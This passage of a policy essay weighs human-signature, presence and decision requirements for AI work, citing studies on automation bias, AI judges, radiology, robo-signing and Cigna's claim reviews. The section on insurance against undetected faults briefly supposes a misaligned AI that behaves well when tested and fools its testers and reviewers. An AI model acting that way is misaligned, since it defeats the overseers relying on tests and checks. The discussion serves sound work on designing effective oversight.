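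Company officers are in a better position, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a false certificate a crime only if the officer knew it was false. A signature on the testing of an AI system could work the same way. It would give the signer a reason to insist on good tests without making them responsible for every output.

### Being judged by a person

A defendant might accept that a machine would judge the case more accurately and still want a person to do it. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) defends this preference on philosophical grounds. The rule of law treats people as able to weigh reasons and plan their lives around known rules. A court fully respects this ability only if the judge also has it and uses it to reach the decision. AI systems don't have it, so their verdicts lack something valuable even when they are correct.

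None of these premises concerns error rates, so better AI leaves the argument standing. Tasioulas thinks people would lose *explainability*, *answerability* and *reciprocity*.

Explainability requires that the legal reasons given for a decision be the ones that produced it. Tasioulas recalls an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It may have been right nearly every time, but for the wrong reason. An AI judge might similarly reach the correct verdict from a statistical pattern, then attach a legal justification that played no part in the decision.

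Answerability means that a judge commits to the law, makes the particular decision and stands behind it. Developers can answer for an AI system in general, but none of them decided the particular case. Reciprocity means that the judge and the litigant recognize each other as people who reason about the same rules. The litigant argues, and the judge shows in the judgment that he or she considered the arguments.

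Other writers put more weight on the fact that a human judge, unlike software, could also be put on trial. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discusses a paper by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson on "role-reversible" judgment, the idea that those who judge should be subject to judgment themselves. *Bearing the Moral Weight* also appeals to shared vulnerability, and argues that when life or liberty is at stake, a moral agent must take responsibility for the decision, however accurate the AI is.

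Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, extends the argument to commercial disputes and asks whether the state should enforce an AI system's decision if, for example, a builder and a client agree to let it settle their quarrel. Meliniotis thinks the difficulty is that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment, not that the technology is still weak.

### Volokh's test for an AI judge

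Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, takes the opposite approach and judges an AI only by the quality of its output. In his proposed test, an AI system and, say, ten human judges would write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's, the AI would be fit to decide cases. Volokh accepts that the United States would probably have to amend its constitution first.

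He compares this step to promoting a young lawyer. Partners at a law firm check each of an associate's drafts until they trust the associate's judgment, then make the associate a partner and stop checking. A court could do the same with an AI assistant whose draft opinions the judges rarely had to revise.

Volokh answers the objection that a machine can't be wise or compassionate by saying that the panel can score opinions for compassion. If the AI wins, litigants will get more compassionate judgments, even though the AI feels nothing. He also isn't troubled that an AI's explanation may not give its real reasons. People often don't know why they reached a conclusion, so a human judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones either. Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment supports him, because the judges' written reasons never mentioned the sympathy that seemed to have influenced them.

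Persuasion is a weaker standard than it looks, though. In one design that Volokh sketches, the AI would write the best opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the most persuasive one. It would therefore start from the conclusions, but Stern (2025), in *Commentary On John Tasioulas*, describes many judges' intuition that judging requires "reasoning towards (and not back from) a conclusion".

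The panel may also share the prejudices that an AI judge was supposed to remove. The federal judges in the car-accident experiment apparently disliked a cap on damages and avoided it. A panel of such judges might find an opinion that avoided the cap more persuasive than one that applied the law. Volokh would test an AI for bias by giving it the same case twice and changing, for example, the witness's race. That would reveal unequal treatment of witnesses, but not a dislike of a rule such as the cap.

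### Whether a human judge shows more respect

Critics of human judges can also appeal to respect for people, the basis of Tasioulas's argument for human judges. Tasioulas cites a study of US asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant assigned to the first judge had a fellow human who could reason and answer for the decision, but the assignment probably affected the outcome more than anything the applicant said.

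*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) describes an imagined new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run AI model applies them. The model also gives advisory opinions, so people can ask it about the law before they act. Human courts rarely offer this, and it is a considerable advantage if the point of the rule of law is to let people plan their lives.

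*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that officials' discretion itself threatens freedom and equality. Someone who depends on an official's judgment is partly in that official's power, even if the official is kind. Automation removes that discretion, though people still write the rules and choose the software.

Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified than a machine's. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may look over a person's failings in public, take a dislike to the person and decide the case in minutes. Many people might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them personally. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a *well-calibrated* machine decision, meaning one from a tool that meets standards of accuracy, due process, privacy and equal treatment. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*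 sums up his proposal as a claim to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than they first appear to. Huq wants machines to handle predictive decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as bail or welfare checks. He would keep machines out of morally charged judgments and many of the matters courts now settle by trial. Tasioulas writes mainly about appeal judges, and he accepts that better results could outweigh the loss of a human process in some settings.

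Public trust is a practical reason, separate from moral standing, to keep people involved for a while, because a government may need public consent to use AI. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. Residents had objected, and the city went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. But the residents' preference left more lead pipes undiscovered, and they might have decided differently if they had seen the two success rates side by side.

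### Hearing an appeal

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. The argument from contestability, which generalises from cases like hers, is that everyone should be able to reach a human, because every system gets some cases wrong, the person affected often knows something the system doesn't, and only a human can listen and correct the mistake.

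Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but a system that errs once in 100 decisions still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million. People need a way to appeal those decisions, but software can hear the appeal. It can explain which rule it applied, ask for a missing document, correct the record and decide again within minutes. The same model might repeat its mistake, so the appeal should go to an independent reviewer, though not necessarily a human one.

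Letting people appeal to a human can also do harm. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that the parents who challenge exam grades are mostly wealthy and that their children's low grades are mostly correct. Suppose a computer gives ten pupils grades that are too low, and all ten appeal, along with 100 pupils whose low grades are right. Human reviewers correct eight of the ten mistakes, but they also raise 20 grades that should have stayed low. The number of wrong grades rises from ten to 22, and the new errors mostly benefit wealthy families.

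Huq concludes that reviewers should examine how the whole tool performs and how to improve it. That would help future applicants, but somebody in Taylor's position needs a home now. A fair system probably needs both to correct errors in an individual's facts quickly and to test the tool regularly.

A person may also accept that the system applied the rule correctly and ask for an exception. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. Tasioulas points out that lawmakers can write some mercy into the rules, for instance by reducing sentences for offenders who repent. But they can't foresee every hardship, so there is a case for letting a person with public authority make exceptions in the remaining cases. That person would be needed only for the few people who ask for an exception.

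### Insurance against faults nobody has found

The supposition that AI makes fewer errors is hard to verify, because nobody can observe a system's true error rate, only its record on tests and past cases. The insurance argument is that a system with a good record may still have a serious fault, so we should keep people in place whose own skills could let them notice the fault or take over when it appears.

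Even a perfect record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a system crashes with probability *p* on each flight, its chance of completing *n* flights without a crash is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after 10,000 flights without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 3,300. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flights without a crash, and the result would apply to future flights only if they resembled those.

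An average can also hide how errors cluster. When human judges make different mistakes, their disagreements alert the appeal courts, but courts that all used the same model would have no such warning. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is a worse problem because it might behave well whenever it detected a test and badly afterwards.

One argument for requiring a human is that an AI system may have fooled its testers. Better measured performance does not answer this argument, because the measurements themselves are in doubt, but a long record in ordinary use gradually weakens it. The argument also assumes that the required person would notice a problem, which is doubtful. A system that had fooled its testers could probably fool an engineer with 40 designs to seal that week. People who can do the work without the system, and who have the power to switch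 it off, offer better protection than people who approve its results one at a time.

Both groups need skills that fade without practice. Tasioulas argues that judges develop theirs by making real decisions, and that discussing hypothetical cases is no substitute. If AI made the real decisions, people would gradually lose the ability to criticise it.

### How malpractice law could push doctors out

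*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how malpractice law could cause this loss of skill. Malpractice law compares a doctor's work with an accepted standard of care, and the paper argues that machine diagnosis will become that standard once it is demonstrably better than human diagnosis. A hospital that relies on its doctors' own judgment would then risk a lawsuit whenever they missed something the machine would have caught.

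At first a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor adds less but still costs as much. In a specialty such as radiology, Froomkin and colleagues expect salaries to fall first, which would slow the switch to machines by making human doctors cheaper. But medical students who care about pay would avoid the field, and in the long run demand for radiologists could shrink to almost nothing. Medical records would then fill with machine diagnoses that few doctors could check, and the quality of care might fall without anyone noticing.

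Their remedy is to change the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis, which is a kind of human requirement. Their argument differs from the usual one because they accept that the machine is better today and would keep the doctor for the sake of later patients.

Equitable Growth objected that doctors can't be replaced so easily, because humans define the diseases and decide afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. That work would keep some doctors employed, but not necessarily radiologists. Berz doubts the legal mechanism, arguing in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that better statistics don't by themselves oblige a doctor to rely on AI. In Berz's view, the duty arises only when institutions have endorsed the system and it is transparent enough for doctors to make informed judgments about the individual patient. If courts agree, the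 pressure on hospitals will build more slowly than Froomkin and colleagues feared.

A reserve of skilled people wouldn't have to handle every case. Suppose a country takes 40 million scans a year and wants 500 competent radiologists, each of whom must read 5,000 scans a year to stay in practice. Together they would need to read 2.5 million scans, about 6% of the total. The machine could check each of these scans after the radiologist had read it, so patients would lose little or nothing. This might not work as well for judges if Tasioulas is right that practice has to involve real decisions.

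### How many wrong verdicts is a human judge worth?

Susskind divides moral arguments for keeping a task human into those that depend at least partly on outcomes and those that depend only on the process. If outcomes matter at all, the results of a good enough machine will outweigh every other consideration. An argument based only on the process would hold however good the machine became.

The arguments from accuracy, deterrence and insurance are all about outcomes, and so is most of the case for appeals. The wish for a human judge is the best candidate for an argument that values the process itself, whatever the outcome. We can test it with an example in which human judges decide 5% of cases wrongly and a machine decides 1% wrongly. In a court system with 50,000 cases a year, the judges would make 2,500 mistakes and the machine 500, so keeping human judges would mean 2,000 more wrong verdicts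 a year.

Volokh would presumably not accept even one of them, since he sees the human process as a means to good results. Hardly anyone cares only about process, which would mean accepting all 2,000, and still accepting the errors if judges got 40 cases in 100 wrong. A judge who was wrong half the time in cases with two possible outcomes would be no more accurate than a coin toss, and the loser would take little comfort from the judge being human.

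Tasioulas writes that reciprocity may lose some or all of its value if a court's decisions are systematically out of line with the law. To what extent better results should outweigh answerability is, he says, a further question, and he doesn't specify how much better they would have to be. By Susskind's test, his argument therefore has a limit, though nobody knows where it is.

Defendants' preferences don't settle whether judges should be human. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. He takes this as a sign that they wanted the respect of a fellow human being. But a guilty defendant has a simpler reason to prefer a judge who makes more mistakes, because some of those mistakes are acquittals, while the victim might prefer the machine.

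Keeping human judges only where the human process matters most would reduce the number of extra wrong verdicts. *Bearing the Moral Weight* singles out decisions about life and liberty. If these were 2,500 of the 50,000 cases, the human process would lead to 100 extra wrong verdicts a year instead of 2,000. But a wrong verdict also does the most damage in these cases, so the higher stakes strengthen the case for an accurate judge as well as the case for a human one.

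Shrinking the gap between the two error rates may be more promising. A judge who hears the parties, reads the machine's analysis and departs from it only for reasons stated in the judgment might err in two cases out of 100. The human process would then produce one more wrong verdict per 100 than the machine, instead of four more. Many people would probably accept that in a murder trial but not for a parking fine. If the judge adopts the machine's answer every time, the extra errors disappear, but the defendant no longer gets what Tasioulas values, a person who has made the decision and can answer for it.

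### Which reasons support a signature, a presence or a decision

Deterrence is the strongest reason to require a signature, as long as the signer can affect how reliable the work is. This favours requiring a few signatures on the design and testing of an AI system over thousands on its individual products. Accuracy is a reason to require a signature on each product only while signers correct more errors than they introduce. Legitimacy adds almost nothing to the case, because people who drive across a bridge want it to stay up and have no claim to a designer who is human like them.

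Presence requirements rest mainly on accuracy and insurance. A second pilot notices the first one's mistakes and can take over when something happens that nobody tested. Both reasons weaken as the automated aircraft builds up a safety record, but the insurance reason weakens slowly, because it takes millions of uneventful flights to show that disasters are very rare. Deterrence is a smaller reason. Pilots on board risk dying in a crash, which motivates them more than any fine, but that motive adds little safety if the autopilot already flies better than they can.

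Of the requirements that a human sign, command or decide, only the last has a reason that doesn't depend on how well the work is done. That reason is strongest when the state takes away someone's liberty, and it requires a judge who has actually made up their own mind. It is much weaker for a tax assessment or a routine loan. People should be able to contest the result in those cases, which is a reason to have a person hear appeals, but the machine can decide everything else.

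## Whether the required human actually checks anything

Nearly every reason for requiring a human holds only if that person examines the work. A second pilot who never looks at the instruments does not make a flight safer. The protection a law gives and the human time it uses therefore both depend on whether people check the work.

*Substantive review* is an examination by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to reach a different result. Without soil data, an engineer can't tell that a foundation is too shallow, even with a week to spare. If an engineer finds the flaw but has no power to hold back the drawings, they can object but can't stop the design from going ahead.

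### How each condition weakens as AI improves

Of the things a reviewer needs to check work properly, time is the easiest to lose. An engineer who reviews 100 designs a year can spend twenty hours on each. If AI increases the number to 4,000 and the office hires nobody, the engineer has half an hour for each. Nobody can tell from the seal on a drawing how long the review took.

When files are too long to read, reviewers rely on summaries, which AI often writes, and they miss whatever the summaries omit. If an AI system overlooked a letter from an applicant's doctor when it made its recommendation, its summary will probably omit the letter too. The reviewer then reads a summary that supports the recommendation and has no reason to open the file.

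Even skilled people can't check output that is beyond what people can understand, as with the building whose safety depends on an AI controller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations of the output don't reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

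The person who must sign usually keeps the formal authority to refuse. But an employee who refuses has to explain the delay to a manager or a client, and if the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, most refusals will turn out to be mistakes. After a few such mistakes, a sensible employee stops refusing.

Someone who meets all four conditions may still miss an error because errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Radiologists increasingly have a job like this, according to Knowable Magazine, looking for the occasional mistake among AI readings that are nearly all correct. Bauer concludes more generally that people lose the ability to override a system precisely when it is good.

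### What oversight policies take for granted

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Hardly any of the 41 cited evidence that people could do what was expected of them.

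Most of the research that Green reviewed suggested that people couldn't oversee algorithms effectively. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. There were exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scored reports of neglect.

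Green's second objection is that a useless check can do harm, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm that the public would otherwise reject. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that "human in the loop" has become a misleading label, like "green" on a polluting product. They suggest asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has measured it. Lawmakers can also give companies a reason to use the label. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

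### Experiments on following a wrong machine

In an experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this design. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

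Those figures show that trained people often don't disagree with a system when it is wrong, even with the scan in front of them and full power to disagree. They don't predict what happens in practice, because no hospital would keep a system that got 12 scans in 40 wrong.

A second experiment, which Bauer cites, used a real system. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans, with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut their average reading time from 14 seconds to about nine. In 8,000 readings, it corrected 833 wrong diagnoses but made 132 right ones wrong. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the AI's help, partly because so few other errors remained. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the software had ever misled them, so asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is a poor way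 to find out.

Better software may make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given high-quality AI read résumés less closely and made worse choices than recruiters given deliberately imperfect AI.

People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In 2024, researchers asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had the model missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

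All of these experiments used AI from before 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. Some doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors, and they scored about 73%, against about 85% for colleagues whose recommendations had none. The errors lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore it.

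*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a real clinic, had a more reassuring result. It tested whether specialists copied from a chatbot that had interviewed their patients first. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who hadn't. The doctors apparently weren't pasting in its assessments, though similar notes could also mean that they paid it little attention.

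### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To make results from different tasks comparable, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. If people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the research teams in the sample happened to find both patterns with the same design:

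| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine over their own judgment, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons test the second result, because few researchers measured the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all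 the searching and data extraction, and the human checks of their work were small. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably well behind the current ones.

If anything, that delay makes the result less favorable to laws that require a human. As models improve, more tasks move from the bird row to the hotel-review row. On this evidence, a law requiring a person's final approval for those tasks will tend to produce worse decisions than the machine alone, though still better ones than the person alone.

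The updated analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The association could have other causes, but it is some evidence against signing and decision requirements, which usually have a person judge the AI's complete answer. A law could instead reserve for people only the parts of a task they still do better.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts in many parts of the United States give judges a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. These estimates come from simple statistical formulas, far weaker than current AI, but judges have used them in real cases for years.

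Judges don't automatically follow risk scores. In the studies that Green reviewed, they frequently detained people whose scores favored release. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether judges in one American city corrected an algorithm's mistakes when making bail decisions. They found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges evidently had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

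Judges did better in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing an algorithm's scores didn't significantly improve their bail decisions, but following the scores alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, because a weak algorithm leaves many errors for a person to correct.

These judges used their authority to disagree. Many of their reviews were substantive by the definition above, and they often made the results worse, so a law that forces people to check does not necessarily reduce errors.

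### When radiologists were right to disagree

The best evidence for human review comes from hospitals, where software looks for blood clots in lung scans. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, followed 32,501 scans over 18 months (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*; summarised in the trade magazine *Respiratory Therapy*). The radiologists agreed with the software on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists then examined the disagreements and found that the radiologists were right in 88.7% of them.

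That makes roughly 700 disagreements, and the radiologists were right in more than 600 of them. They found 483 clots that the software had missed, about 15% of the total. A regulator who saw only the 97.8% agreement rate might have concluded that the radiologists were approving everything.

Two things limit the result. The specialists apparently reviewed only the disagreements, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed wouldn't show up. The software also missed 15% of clots, which makes it clearly worse than the radiologists, who caught 99.2% with its help. As with the bird pictures, Vaccaro and colleagues would expect a person to add something in this situation. If the software missed one clot in 10,000, a radiologist would have very little left to catch.

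Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists using similar software for longer. The study covered 117,063 scans in a hospital system that introduced the software between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. Patient mortality didn't change, and the time from order to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. That figure includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone looked at the images. Meanwhile, the average radiologist went from reading about five of these scans a month to ten.

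The radiologists also differed a great deal from each other, even after five years. Some rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. All met the same legal requirement to sign the report.

### The foreclosure affidavits

The reviewers in these studies had much more reason to be careful than people who sign documents in bulk for an employer, because a missed clot can kill.

During the American housing crisis, lenders who wanted to take back homes through the courts needed an affidavit from someone who swore to personal knowledge of the facts of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed them for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left about a minute for each if he did nothing else all day. In a Maine case he admitted that he looked at little more than the figures and signed without a notary present, although the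 document said otherwise. Employees of other large banks described similar work, and the press called them robo-signers.

The lawyers who questioned Stephan uncovered the practice because their clients had contested the foreclosures, but most homeowners didn't contest theirs. Many of them had stopped paying, so an unread affidavit was often correct, and a judge who saw only the paper couldn't tell which affidavits were wrong.

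The Maine judge set aside an early ruling in the lender's favor and made the lender pay costs. In the autumn of 2010, GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures in much of the country. In 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to reform, and the next year the five largest reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to review the records themselves and barred companies from paying staff by volume in a way that encouraged haste. An independent monitor tested samples of the companies' work. A court also sentenced the head of DocX, a document company, to five years in prison after its staff forged signatures on more than a million papers.

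Foreclosures slowed from an average of 305 days in late 2010 to 348 a year later, according to RealtyTrac, a property data company. New York began to require lawyers to vouch personally for the papers, and new cases there fell sharply. But the suspensions and the court backlog also caused delays, so the extra 43 days don't measure how much longer signers spent reading. Nobody can look through a loan file in a minute, so the settlement must have raised review time somewhat, but this took a national scandal, billions of dollars and continuing inspections.

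### An insurer's doctors and 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a US health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the treatments on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If they didn't match, Cigna could refuse to pay for the treatment as medically unnecessary. Its own policies required a doctor to make that decision.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors rejected these claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told them. Over two months in 2022, the doctors turned down more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported the allegation that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in a month. At 1.2 seconds each, that would take 20 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 5,000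 hours, or a month's work for about 30 doctors.

Cigna disputes this account of the system. It said that PxDx used no AI, covered common and fairly cheap tests, and was used only after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said that most patients paid nothing extra when it refused a claim (Hilton 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Few patients complained, but that proves little if, as the plaintiffs allege, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a refusal (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*).

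In March 2025 a federal judge, Dale Drozd, ruled against three plaintiffs on their PxDx claims because the system hadn't processed their bills. But he rejected Cigna's argument that a medical director makes the decision if an algorithm reaches it and the director "pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plain words of the insurance plan.

His ruling helps distinguish substantive review from nominal review, but he was only interpreting the wording of a plan. He also didn't need to decide how long a doctor must take, because 1.2 seconds is too short by any standard. A thirty-second review would be harder to judge. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves decisions on medical necessity for qualified professionals, but it sets no minimum time either. It is not publicly known whether Cigna's doctors now take longer.

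### Blaming the nearest person

The required human may end up taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can shield the machine and its maker from blame, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

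One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had designed a job in which pilots mostly watched the automation and then needed their full skill within seconds.

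In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept misclassifying her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

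Elish's idea applies only partly here, as in many real cases, because Vasquez had some control and could have braked if she had been watching. The question is whether it was realistic to expect a person to stay alert for months while supervising software that almost never required her to intervene. Uber had decided to put one person in the car instead of two.

Blaming the signer also weakens the incentive to fix the cause. Green makes this argument about governments, where vendors and senior officials can shift responsibility for an algorithm's errors to the clerk who approved its result. In the foreclosure cases, by contrast, the banks paid the settlement, and they could address the cause by hiring more signers.

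### Penalties large enough to prove that someone is checking

If a company rather than the signer faces the penalty, it might pay for substantive review to protect itself. Bauer's 2026 paper models this for contracts in which a firm sells AI-produced expert work and promises that its people can step in when the AI fails. The client can't tell whether the promise is true, because the documents look the same whether the firm's experts could step in or are just bored.

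A firm can prove that its experts actually check the AI's work by promising to pay if the work fails. Suppose a failure costs the client $1 million, but the client can prove the failure in court only half the time. To cover the client's average loss, the firm must promise $2 million for each proven failure. Only a firm whose experts catch the AI's mistakes can afford this promise, because it will seldom have to pay.

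More generally, the payment must be at least this multiple of the client's loss:

*m* = 1 / [*θ*(1 − *ξκ*)]

Here *θ* is the basic chance of proving a failure, *ξ* measures how far the checkers rely on the same AI model that produced the work, and *κ* is the share of AI errors the two would have in common. If *θ* is 0.6 and *ξκ* is 0.25, the multiple is about 2.2. Using the same model to produce and check the work raises the multiple, because the checkers overlook the errors the model made.

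Courts often treat payments far above the actual loss as penalties and refuse to enforce them. American courts are strict about this. Since 2015, English courts have allowed a larger payment if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. Keeping capable humans behind an AI system might count as such an interest, but only if firms are actually selling that service. They can't sell it credibly unless courts enforce the promise.

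In the model, the market therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, courts enforce large payments and clients get real oversight. In the other, courts award only the actual loss, so nobody can show that their oversight is real. A shock can push the market from the first to the second. Bauer's example is the withdrawal of insurance for generative AI in January 2026, which leaves firms without the money to back promises of large payments. A brief withdrawal has no lasting effect, but if it lasts long enough, courts stop seeing an interest to protect, and restoring the insurance doesn't restore the old practice.

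All this is still hypothetical. Bauer chose the model's numbers from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from contracts, and knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest. Clients and firms may also be able to get much the same result by wording the contract differently, in which case the only loss would be the cost of redrafting. In the model, a heavy penalty improves oversight only if the company can pay it, the victim can prove the failure and a court will enforce it. None of these conditions is certain when the failure lies in work that few people understand.

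### Whether the law can force a real check

Lawmakers mostly leave the quality of a check to professional boards, employers and courts. Lawmakers could demand more, as they already do in one area of medicine.

In 1988 Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that test for cervical cancer, after reports that overworked technicians were missing tumours. Under the resulting regulations, a technician may examine at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Someone else must re-examine at least a tenth of the cases judged negative. When machines began to select the parts of a slide for technicians to examine, regulators counted a slide examined only in those parts as half a slide, which raised the daily limit for such slides to 200.

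A cap like this guarantees that reviewers have time to check, which would have stopped both the foreclosure signers and Cigna's doctors. But reviewers may not use that time. An office worker can open a file, do something else for five minutes and approve it unread. A fixed number also doesn't suit every task. Five minutes may be too much for a routine insurance claim that software has checked well, and far too little for a 400-page design. The number also goes out of date, and if the regulator doesn't revise it, every increase in output will need a matching increase in staff.

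Another method is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors first make an independent assessment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* proposes recording the first answer, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can see how often the AI led reviewers to change a right answer to a wrong one. This is the surest way to get a genuine human opinion, but it takes as long as doing the work without AI, so a law could reasonably require it only for a sample of cases. It also doesn't help with tasks that people can't do themselves.

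Planted errors test attention directly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, then records whether the screener notices. A regulator could do the same with insurance claims or building plans. Suppose an official approves 2,000 cases a year, and ten contain planted errors that any careful reader would find. An official who reads only 20% of the files has about a one in ten million chance of catching all ten (0.2<sup>10</sup>). One who reads 90% will catch all ten about a third of the time, so a regulator should tolerate a miss or two. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help with the problem that Wolfe found.

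Choosing which errors to plant is difficult. A missing page is easy to fake and easy to spot, but officials might learn to look only for that. The regulator can imitate the subtle faults of an advanced AI system only if it already knows what they look like. Someone must also remove every planted error that officials miss before anyone constructs a building based on it.

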